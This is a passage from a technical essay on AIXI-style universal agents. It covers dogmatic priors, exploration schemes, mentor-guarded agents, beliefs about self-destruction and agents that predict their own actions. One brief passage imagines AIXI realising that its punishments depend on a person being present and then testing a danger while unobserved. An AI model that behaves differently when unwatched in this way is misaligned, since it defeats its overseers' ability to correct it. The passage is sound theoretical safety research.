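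Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, has an additional weakness. It considers programs up to a length l and gives each of them t computing steps per decision. It searches for proofs that a program never overstates the value of its own policy, then follows the proven program that claims the highest value. Leike describes a universal machine on which no program qualifies. At each step, this machine spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and would output an impossible value of 2 if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine gives the same results as an ordinary one from programs of the same length. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, these axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl, which relies on proofs from them, never finds a program it can follow. Leike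 calls this the Gödel prior, although every environment keeps its ordinary weight. The failure comes from the agent's need for proof, not from a mistaken belief about its body.

### Making the agent explore

Even on an ordinary machine, AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau that, whatever the universal prior, there are computable environments in which AIXI settles for a good enough strategy and misses a better one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying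 it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward, and further trials are no longer worthwhile. The robot on the dogmatic machine starts out 99 per cent sure, without needing any such experience.

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring looks bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. If that amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for an entire effective horizon, the span of future steps whose rewards carry nearly all the weight. The threshold falls towards zero over time. On every universal machine, BayesExp's average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero, provided the horizon doesn't grow too fast.

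A robot running BayesExp would eventually move its left arm. If it is 99 per cent sure of the threat, a trial that settles the question yields about 0.08 bits of information in expectation, and BayesExp's threshold for exploring eventually drops below that. But the robot still considers ruin 99 per cent likely when it moves the arm. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its exploration rule depends only on expected information, so the robot would also move its left arm if it had good reason to be 99 per cent sure that a saw was running beside that arm.

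In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero over time under any prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding Thompson sampling to AIXI. Under Leike's version of the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred produces an environment without the threat. If each draw governs 459 steps and the robot sends one command per second, the robot draws such an environment about every 13 hours, and then moves its left arm if that environment rewards doing so. With a threat of 30 bits instead of seven, the average wait would exceed 15,000 years. The choice of machine therefore no longer affects the robot's eventual behavior, but it can still affect everything the robot does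 within its working life.

More recent designs also force the agent to try its untested actions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, its value converges to the optimum in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random actions to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. It shows that the resulting agent ends up within a margin of the optimum that depends on how often the agent acts at random.

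Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment will be either destroyed or incapacitated, provided that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever. Such an agent must keep trying everything. If it gave up some course of action after n attempts, it would fail in a computable environment that matches its whole history but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. If some kind of attempt destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability each time, the agent is eventually destroyed unless it loses all access to ways of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call that loss of access incapacitation, because an agent that cannot reach anything dangerous cannot do much else either.

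Under such a guarantee, the robot would use its left arm, but it would also put both arms into the saw unless it could no longer reach the saw. Doing so wouldn't violate the guarantee, because the standard is the best policy from the agent's present position, and a robot with no arms may well be doing the best it can.

Limiting exploration to a training period would reduce the danger but might not remove the dogma. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter argues that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced to, while a bad prior can include environments that training cannot rule out and that turn disastrous later. For example, suppose the machine gives high prior weight to the hypothesis that commands to the left arm are harmless for the first million steps and ruinous afterwards. If the designers make the robot use the arm during those steps,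 every result fits both this hypothesis and the ordinary one. When the training ends, the robot stops using the arm. Because a million is a simple number, this delayed threat takes only slightly more bits to specify than the original.

### Optimistic and pessimistic agents

An optimistic agent acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the most reward among those its data have not ruled out. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents learn to act optimally if their class of hypotheses is finite, or if it is compact, so that finitely many members can approximate the rest as closely as one likes. The agent ignores the hypotheses' weights when choosing, so a threat of seven bits influences it no more than one of 7,000. If any remaining hypothesis predicts more reward from the left arm, the robot tries that arm.

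The class of all computable environments is neither finite nor compact, and for every untried action it contains some hypothesis that predicts the maximum reward. The designer therefore has to choose a smaller list of hypotheses, and what the robot tries with its body then depends on that list instead of on the universal machine. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also warns that optimistic agents are vulnerable to traps. For example, the robot will touch the saw if any hypothesis on the list predicts a reward for doing so.

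*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) examines agents with the opposite attitude. They assign no probability to whether their world is safe or risky, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and prepare for the worse case. In the experiments, agents chose between options, one of which could be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents, included for comparison, started with a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 for a risky world, and 0.99 was correct. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct prior and always chose the option with the highest expected reward behaved almost exactly like the agent that assigned no probability. Preparing for the worst, like optimism, thus removes the influence of the machine's weights on this question. But the agent would still not move its left arm as long as the threat remained among the possibilities.

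### A horizon of one step and a world without lasting harm

Leike and Hutter suggest that an agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because "no threat of hell can deter it". In their example, the agent predicts bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make a far-sighted AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent with a horizon of one step escapes because, once it has learned that the policy is about to make a mistake, it expects no reward from obeying and so loses nothing by departing.

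This doesn't carry over to the arm. The environment ν gives zero reward at the same step as the departure, so even a one-step agent compares a reward of 0.5 from its right arm with less than 0.01 from its left. It would try the left arm only when the right arm could earn almost no reward. A short horizon removes only threats that take effect later, and some of these are real. A robot that ignores everything after the next reward will overload a motor for an immediate reward and burn it out.

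Another way to remove the threat is to exclude irreversible mistakes from the agent's hypotheses, not just from the world. Leike cites a result of Hutter's about agents that consider only ergodic Markov decision processes, environments with a fully visible state in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the effective horizon keeps growing, such an agent learns to act optimally whatever its prior weights. The environment ν is not in this class because once its rewards fall to zero, no action can restore them. AIXI does consider ν, so it can continue to expect ruin from using its left arm even in a world where every mistake can be undone.

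The growing horizon is essential because, with a fixed discount factor of 0.99, going 459 steps without reward is nearly as bad as never receiving reward again, and an environment with such a penalty can still be ergodic. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on the fixed policy under these conditions too.

An agent that has a growing horizon and considers only recoverable environments would learn to use its left arm if doing so increased its reward. But it would be certain that it could recover from any damage, and no experience could change that belief, because none of its hypotheses includes a permanent loss. It would have no reason to treat the saw differently from any other untried object.

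### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that cannot tell an empty threat from a real one without testing it can let someone else do the testing. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching the result. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

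Ebtekar and Cohen go further and use fear as a safety device. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step one million.

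Their first theorem implies that this agent almost always does at least about as well as its best mentor. The choice of machine affects the bound only through the logarithm of the true environment's prior weight. A seven-bit dogma adds about 4.9 to the magnitude of this logarithm, which slows learning but does not determine the outcome. If a mentor earns more by using the left arm, the robot learns to earn about as much.

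A second theorem, about safety, applies to any event E that a program of K(E) bits can recognize. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never brings about E until a mentor has done so. If recognizing a command to the left arm takes 20 bits, L has to be about a million times 2^C to keep the robot from being the first to send one. The robot then avoids using both its left arm and the saw until a mentor has tried them.

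This protection depends on the machine because K(E) does. If the program that recognizes a hand entering the saw is ten bits longer on one machine than on another, the theorem requires L to be 1,024 times as large, apart from any change in C. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their agent cannot distinguish good novelties from bad ones. With a large enough L, the agent would never move a sound left arm that no mentor had used.

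## The falling anvil: beliefs about damage and death

The robot in the last section could believe that moving its left arm would stop its rewards, as it does in ν, without believing that anything could damage it. Some critics argue that AIXI cannot form a true belief about its own destruction, whichever universal machine it uses. Suppose the robot's control computer stands in its workshop, and the robot is strong enough to lift an anvil over it. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation.

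In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) defends this view in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional supporter of AIXI. He argues that AIXI treats the world as a mechanism for producing percepts and has no hypothesis in which a physical object computes its choices. It is hard to guess what AIXI would expect after the anvil falls. It might expect to go on seeing the workshop, to see it more clearly without a gritty lens in the way, or even to lift heavier objects without a clumsy body.

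*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) treats the difficulty behind the anvil as part of an unsolved problem, naturalized induction, in which an agent must predict a world that contains and computes it. Limiting the agent to small programs does not solve the problem. An inductor that considers every program running for at most t steps per turn must run for more than t steps, and so must any world that contains it. Soares concludes that such an inductor gives zero probability to its own existence. This argument shows that the inductor cannot simulate that world exactly, but it could still describe the world roughly. As Xia points out, a small program can encode generalizations about larger ones, and "the computer in the corner stops working if something crushes it" is a short generalization.

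### What AIXI can expect after the anvil lands

A hypothesis on which the anvil cuts the robot off from the world is easy to construct. Take any environment ν, and let f be a rule that leaves the robot's commands unchanged until it drops the anvil and replaces every later command with "do nothing". Then

ν′(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ f(a₁…aₜ))

is also an environment in AIXI's class, because a program can apply f and then run ν. Another rule could scramble the later commands instead of ignoring them. A further few lines of code could blank the camera image and set all later rewards to zero. Every universal machine gives each of these hypotheses some weight, so AIXI can expect the anvil to end its influence, its sight and its rewards.

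Bensinger answers that the weight will be too small to matter. However complicated the robot's past, some program reproduces it and then continues in the same way. A program that reproduces it but then stops needs an extra rule that the robot has never seen in use. He compares the robot to someone who keeps getting burned while making toast one morning. That person would not conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt.

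This argument works for programs that only continue a pattern. It works much less well for a program that simulates a world and reads the robot's percepts from it, for example from the wires of the robot's camera and reward sensor. An anvil in that world crushes wires like anything else, so the picture goes blank without an extra rule, and the program would need one to keep the picture clear. Whether a dead wire counts as a reward of zero depends on how the designers encode rewards. Which kind of program is shorter depends on the robot's experience and, while that experience is brief, also on the reference machine.

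Curiosity alone would not make AIXI drop the anvil, because it explores only when it expects more reward from doing so. Suppose AIXI earns 0.9 per step, and most of its hypotheses predict that dropping the anvil will make no difference. A few hypotheses, with total probability b, predict a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. Others, with total probability p, predict zero reward forever. Dropping the anvil then gains 0.1 per step with probability b and loses 0.9 per step with probability p, so AIXI drops it only if b is more than nine times p. Suppose also that the shortest program in each of these two groups supplies nearly all of the group's probability. If the two programs are equally long, b and p are about equal and AIXI does not drop the anvil. If the program that predicts the higher reward is four bits shorter, b is about 16 times p and AIXI drops it. Changing the universal machine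 can easily shift the difference between the programs' lengths by four bits.

AIXI could learn about damage from experience before its robot touches an anvil. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes a training period of barely safe damage, such as holding a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning, and that human trainers can only punish AIXI for approaching dangers they know about. AIXI would also notice that the punishments depend on a person being near the button that delivers them, and might test a cliff edge when nobody is there.

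A commenter on the dialogue imagines AIXI running on several linked computers in different cities. When someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. These losses are ordinary percepts, so AIXI can learn the pattern on any universal machine. It cannot learn from the loss of the last computer, so its prediction for that case depends on whether the general rule is shorter than the rule with an exception for the last one. Another commenter reports that Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because an agent can build a model of its own hardware by watching itself act through its camera. Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death.

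### Damage to the agent's own choosing

The reply about computable environments covers anything that happens to a command after AIXI has issued it, but not damage to the process that chooses the command. With 0.99 discounting, AIXI computes the value of a history h as

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [0.01 · r + 0.99 · V(hae)]

where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and hae is the history extended by one action and one percept. The same maximum appears again inside V(hae), and at every later step. AIXI therefore plans on the assumption that it will always choose the best action in future, whatever has happened to its hardware by then.

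*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave, but AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose the right command in such a room earns 1 and any other earns 0, and that radiation makes the computer choose a wrong command half the time. A clean room next door earns 0.6 per step. The irradiated room yields 0.5 per step on average, but AIXI values it at 1.

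AIXI would not lower this estimate even after a thousand mistakes. The robot's history shows that it issued wrong commands and earned nothing for them, as AIXI would have predicted. Environments assign no probabilities to actions, so the wrong commands do not change the environments' weights. No choice of reference machine helps, because the machine determines only the weights. If the radiation instead flipped bits in the cable between the computer and the motors, the history would show the right commands followed by poor results, and AIXI would learn to avoid the room.

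Wyeth and Hutter devised a fix for this case that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen throughout its past and attributes any departure from them to the environment. The robot would then find that its chosen command earns only 0.5 on average in the irradiated room, and would move next door. Another approach is to use agents that predict their own actions.

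Memory raises a similar difficulty, because AIXI takes its stored history as given. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) study agents whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. They find that in some environments only truly random behavior is optimal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, calls for agents that reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts that can change. Theories without a boundary between agent and world are attempts to describe such agents.

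Soares offers an example in which thinking has physical effects. A box contains ten prizes, and an agent can take one or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that a model with a strict boundary between agent and environment cannot represent this situation. Wyeth considers the example a poor one. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware performs, it can learn that some of them are followed by heat and an empty box. If it has no such control, it can still learn that it will heat up and lose the prizes, but it cannot choose to think less, and a more accurate belief would not change that.

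### Death as missing probability

The anvil debate leaves open whether a blank screen with zero reward is really death, but Martin and colleagues show that the answer makes no difference to AIXI's decisions. They treat measure loss as the chance of death and compare each environment μ with a second environment μ′. When μ stops producing percepts, μ′ instead produces a special percept with zero reward and repeats it forever.

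Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ and μ′, because silence and zero reward both add nothing to the value. An agent can therefore avoid death without explicitly representing it. A proposal in Bensinger's dialogue would add halting programs or a symbol for death to AIXI's hypotheses. The theorem makes this proposal much less interesting. Adding them might change the weights, but a hypothesis that ends in silence and one that ends in endless zeros already lead to the same choices.

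The equivalence depends on the reward scale. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the same agent takes an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available. In ordinary decision problems, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but here it can change the ranking because the value of death stays at zero while the values of other outcomes shift.

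Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which action the agent prefers, even if all rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the environment has a one-half chance of ending before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If we subtract c from both rewards, the values become 1 − c and (2 − c)/3, and the second is larger when c exceeds 1/2. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, for example, the agent does better by taking the deadly action.

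The designers' reward scale thus determines how bad death is for AIXI, and the reference machine affects how likely AIXI initially thinks death is. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose dangers of its own.

### What an agent learns from surviving

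An agent can observe that it has survived a step, but never that it has died. Martin and colleagues study how this affects AIXI's beliefs. They call an environment safe if it never has measure loss, and risky otherwise. In a safe environment, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death at the next step tends to zero (Theorem 9).

For a risky environment μ, they consider its normalized version μ_norm, which makes the same predictions about everything except that the agent always survives. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the probabilities of survival that μ gave at each step. After t survived steps,

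odds of μ against μ_norm = initial odds · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₜ

Since no factor exceeds one, AIXI's odds for μ relative to μ_norm can never rise (Theorem 10). The reference machine sets the initial odds.

If the risky hypothesis assigns a 1 per cent risk of death to each step, each survived step multiplies its odds by 0.99. About 69 survived steps halve the odds (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), which cancels one bit of initial odds in its favor, and 690 steps cancel ten bits. If the risk is one in a million and the robot acts once per second, cancelling a single bit takes about eight days.

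If the risk is real, an agent has only a 2^(−n) chance of surviving long enough to cancel n bits of its initial odds, whatever the level of risk. For example, suppose 1,024 robots in a workshop each face a 1 per cent risk of destruction per step, and all use a machine that favors the risky hypothesis by ten bits. After 690 steps, about one robot is still running, and it considers the two hypotheses equally likely. A typical robot lasts around 100 steps, during which its odds shift by only about a bit and a half. Survival therefore lowers the odds of the risky hypothesis on every machine, but most robots in real danger are destroyed before those odds have changed much.

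Watching the other 1,023 robots break down wouldn't help the survivor choose between μ and μ_norm, because both predict those breakdowns and differ only about the survivor itself. A person in the same position would infer "I am like them", but Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot place itself in such a class. AIXI can instead weigh the two hypotheses by program length. A law that covers every robot in the workshop may well be shorter than the same law with an exception for the one whose percepts AIXI receives. But the exception can't add much length. If a program computes μ exactly, adding a general normalization routine turns it into a program for μ_norm, so the difference is at most the length of that routine on the reference machine.

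Martin and colleagues describe the agent's growing confidence as an observation selection effect, since AIXI only sees histories in which it is alive. Each update is still correct by Bayes' rule, because survival is more likely in a safe world.

Their Theorem 11 states that in a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death along its actual sequence of actions tends to zero over time "with μ-probability 1". In the workshop, however, the probability of surviving t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which also tends to zero. Surviving forever therefore has probability zero, and so does every set of endless histories, including the set in which AIXI's estimate converges. Here the phrase can mean only that the histories in which convergence fails have probability zero, which is true but does not establish what will probably happen to a robot.

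The proof does show that the total expected squared difference between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm is at most ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for μ_norm. If percepts came from μ_norm, AIXI's estimate would therefore converge to zero with probability one. When the risk is constant, μ_norm gives the probabilities of percepts conditional on survival so far, so the result describes what to expect of a robot given that it is still running after a very long time.

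In some risky environments, an agent has a positive probability of surviving forever. If the risk of death at step t is 1/(t+1)², for instance, that probability is one half. But then the true risk also tends to zero, so AIXI is right to stop expecting death. The theorem therefore shows AIXI becoming wrongly confident only conditional on survival, in the rare case where the agent has kept surviving a danger that hasn't gone away.

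### Dangers the agent avoids

All this concerns the actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues add an example with a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping, means certain death. If AIXI never jumps, the odds between μ and μ_norm never change, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. In their words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Leike and Hutter describe the same gap between tried and untried actions in AIXI's estimates of value.

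The reference machine can determine which side of this gap a danger falls on. Suppose the robot can work in a corridor that earns 0.6 per step, or in a shaft that earns 1 per step but may carry a 1 per cent risk of death each time. With 0.99 discounting, always using the shaft is worth 1 if it is safe and about 0.50 if the risk is real. The robot therefore prefers the shaft unless it is at least about 80 per cent sure that the risk is real.

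On a machine that gives the two hypotheses equal starting weight, the robot enters the shaft. Each step it survives makes it more confident that the shaft is safe, so it never has a reason to leave, even if the risk is real and the corridor was the better choice. On a machine that favors the risky hypothesis by two bits, the odds are 4 to 1 and the robot stays in the corridor. Its probability for the risky hypothesis then remains at 80 per cent forever, even if the shaft is safe.

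A prior can also contain an expectation of death that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. By the mixing lemma, a prior can put half its weight on an environment that copies ξ for 1,000 steps and then stops producing percepts, and leave the other half on ξ. An AIXI with this prior initially counts all rewards after step 1,000 at half their normal weight, which makes it more short-sighted. A single percept at step 1,001 rules out the added environment. The belief in certain death at a fixed step is therefore the easiest of these beliefs to correct, provided the agent survives past that step.

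### Ignorance instead of death

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in a loop, even if nothing is about to fall on the robot's computer. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance instead of death. If a hypothesis gives two percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the true probability of the first could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability measures, called a credal set, that covers every way of distributing the missing 0.1.

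An agent needs a rule for choosing under such ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, a way of computing expected values when probabilities don't add up to one. For the semimeasures they consider, it equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the credal set. The agent therefore assumes that whatever its hypothesis leaves open will turn out to give the lowest possible reward.

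If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, and the Choquet integral then provably equals AIXI's usual value function. AIXI as usually defined therefore acts the same whether it expects to die or merely has no prediction.

The readings can differ when zero is not a possible reward, as in the perilous environment, where every percept carries a reward of 1 or 2. If the agent always takes action 2, the rewards that arrive contribute 2/3 as before. The probability missing at step t is 1 − 2^(−t), and the agent now assumes a reward of 1 for that missing probability instead of nothing. This adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The table also gives the values under Solomonoff normalization, which makes survival certain.

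| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, with 0 added to the possible rewards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

Adding a reward of zero to the list of possible percepts reverses the agent's choice in the middle two rows, even though the environment never gives that reward. None of these differences comes from the reference machine, because the environment and its probabilities are the same in every row.

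The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that, with suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below. This is not generally possible under the death reading once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalization might be better. Normalization would remove only the hypotheses in which percepts stop, so a normalized AIXI could still expect the anvil to leave it with a blank screen and no reward forever. How strongly it expected this would still depend on the choice of universal machine.

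## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI misjudges the irradiated room because its hypotheses read its actions as input and give them no probabilities. An alternative is to predict actions and percepts together. The universal machine then takes no input from the agent and runs a program that writes the whole history as one string of alternating actions and percepts. Such a *joint hypothesis* has to account for the robot's commands as well as the images from its camera. For example, a short program might produce both by simulating a workshop and the control computer inside it.

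### What an action is evidence of

The most direct agent of this kind is Joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed it because researchers usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Its mixture J averages all joint hypotheses λ (lambda) with the weights of a universal prior:

J(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ w(λ) · λ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ)

To choose an action, the agent needs the probability of each percept e after a history h and an action a. By the definition of conditional probability,

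J(e | ha) = J(hae) / J(ha) = Σ [w(λ) · λ(ha) / J(ha)] · λ(e | ha)

The expression in square brackets is the weight of λ once the agent takes the action into account. The factor λ(ha) is the product of the probabilities that λ gave to all the percepts so far and to all the actions, including a. For two joint hypotheses, therefore,

odds after h and a = initial odds × ratio of the actions' probabilities × ratio of the percepts' probabilities

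AIXI's update lacks the middle factor. Joint AIXI otherwise plans as AIXI does, but uses J(e | ha) in place of AIXI's prediction. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of evidential decision theory, which values an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory values an action only by its effects.

The middle factor has no effect if the prior treats agent and environment as independent, meaning that every joint hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment and its weight is the product of their separate weights. The policies' probabilities then cancel out of the prediction, leaving AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. But this independence generally fails when a machine writes both actions and percepts from one program, because a single routine can contribute to both.

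Suppose that the robot with the untried left arm earns 0.5 per step with its right arm and considers two joint hypotheses. Under the threat hypothesis, a command to the left arm ends all rewards, and the robot sends one with a probability of only 0.001 per step. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the left arm earns 1, and the robot uses it half the time. The initial odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the threat hypothesis. AIXI would give the left arm a 1 per cent chance of success and keep it still. Joint AIXI treats a command to the left arm as evidence against the threat hypothesis, because the robot would rarely send one if that hypothesis were true. The odds become 99 × 0.001 to 1 × 0.5, so the ordinary hypothesis has a probability of about 83 per cent, and the robot moves its left arm at the first step.

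Now suppose the robot's designers first make it use the right arm for ten steps. The threat hypothesis gave each of those commands a probability of 0.999 and the ordinary one gave it 0.5, so each command nearly doubles the odds of the threat, which end at about 100,000 to 1. A command to the left arm would then lower them only to about 200 to 1, and the robot never sends one. The robot has treated its own actions as evidence for the threat, although no percept bore on it. If the reference machine instead made left-arm commands equally likely under both hypotheses, Joint AIXI would agree with AIXI throughout. The choice of reference machine therefore determines both the initial odds of the threat and how the robot's own actions change them.

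### A reward that repeats the action

Wyeth and Hutter test Joint AIXI in perhaps the simplest environment, which has two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward equal to the action. If the program for this environment has 20 bits, AIXI's mixture always assigns the true sequence of rewards a probability of at least 2^(−20), as with the echo program earlier.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. By Theorem 7, the probability it gives to the true rewards falls to zero along some sequence of actions. Theorem 8 follows directly, and states that Joint AIXI's probabilities for percepts are not guaranteed to stay above any fixed fraction of AIXI's. This happens because a joint hypothesis has to predict the actions too. If a hypothesis combines the right rule for rewards with coin flips for the actions, its weight halves at every step relative to any hypothesis that predicts the actions correctly,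 even one that is wrong about what comes next.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies prediction without an agent, constructs the bad sequence. Given a number n, a program starts with an empty string and approximates the mixture from below. Whenever it finds that adding some bit would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), it adds the opposite bit. Each addition uses up at least 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the program makes only finitely many additions, then searches forever without finding another. Both continuations of the final string z therefore have probability at most 2^(−n), but z is quite probable because the program needs only n to produce it. For n = 30, the probability of z is about 1/900, and the probability that any bit follows, given z, is about one in 600,000, apart from constant factors.

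Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger n, then write every bit twice, treating the first copy as an action and the second as its reward. Any program that wrote the original string and stopped has a counterpart, longer by a fixed number of bits, that writes each bit twice but stops after the first copy of the last one, before its reward. Programs that stop before the next reward therefore repeatedly hold at least a fixed share of the weight. The probability of the wrong reward does tend to zero. But if we read missing probability as death, a robot whose reward has matched its action a million times will still repeatedly assign at least the same fixed probability to dying before the next reward.

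Choosing a different universal machine would not help. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results don't depend on the machine, and the same sequence even works for all machines, because changing the machine alters the relevant probabilities by at most constant factors. Only the size of the recurring doubt depends on the machine. If the routine for doubling bits takes 30 bits, the proof guarantees a doubt of only about one in a billion.

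In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) suspect that the failure affects some, but not all, of the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below and that stay within a constant factor of the universal mixture. That is plausible, because two such semimeasures can lose probability at different moments. If one loses it just before the next action instead of just before the reward, its predictions of rewards don't suffer. But the equivalence between machines and weights that Sterkenburg reports suggests that no choice of weights in an ordinary universal mixture avoids the failure.

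It is unknown whether Joint AIXI would ever take these actions. No program can compute the sequence, and in the proof an adversary in effect chooses the agent's actions. In this environment, an agent that understood its rewards would take action 1 forever, which is easy to predict.

Normalization removes much of the problem. By Theorem 10, if a computable rule fixes some of the bits in a sequence, the normalized mixture's probability for those bits tends to one, however irregular the other bits are. It follows (Theorem 11) that Joint AIXI with normalization learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

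Even with normalization, learning can be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the errors on repeated bits can add up to infinity, but for a mixture like AIXI's, which receives actions as input, they add up to at most about 0.69 times the length of the shortest program for the rule. When the sum is infinite, as it is for some sequences of actions, the normalized agent becomes ever more confident that its next reward will match its action, while remaining certain that the match will fail some day. With 0.99 discounting this hardly matters, since the probability it gives to a mismatch in the next 459 steps still tends to zero. Such sequences are also rare, since every computable probability measure assigns the set of them probability zero.

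Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging and lets only percepts change the weights. Up to constant factors, this mixture gives percepts at least as much probability as AIXI or Joint AIXI does. Although the agent's actions don't change the weights, they can still count as evidence within a single hypothesis. For example, J is itself one of the joint hypotheses, and its predictions still depend on what the agent's actions imply.

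### An agent with a separate model of itself

Another way to predict one's own actions is to keep two mixtures. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which combines AIXI's mixture over environments with a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies. It updates ζ on its own actions, as if watching another agent. With 0.99 discounting, its value for a history h is

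V(h) = Σₐ ζ(a | h) · Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [0.01 · r + 0.99 · V(hae)]

This formula takes an average over actions, weighted by ζ, where AIXI's takes a maximum. Self-AIXI takes the action that would be best if ζ chose all the later ones. Catt and colleagues wanted to model learning systems that reuse the results of earlier planning instead of searching through future actions at every step.

This also changes how the agent treats the irradiated room, where half the robot's commands come out wrong. After enough mistakes, ζ predicts more of them. Even if the current command is correct and earns 1, staying is worth about 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The clean room is worth 0.6, so the robot leaves. Wyeth argues the same about a related agent, which plans one step at a time and needs no special correction for damage to its own choices.

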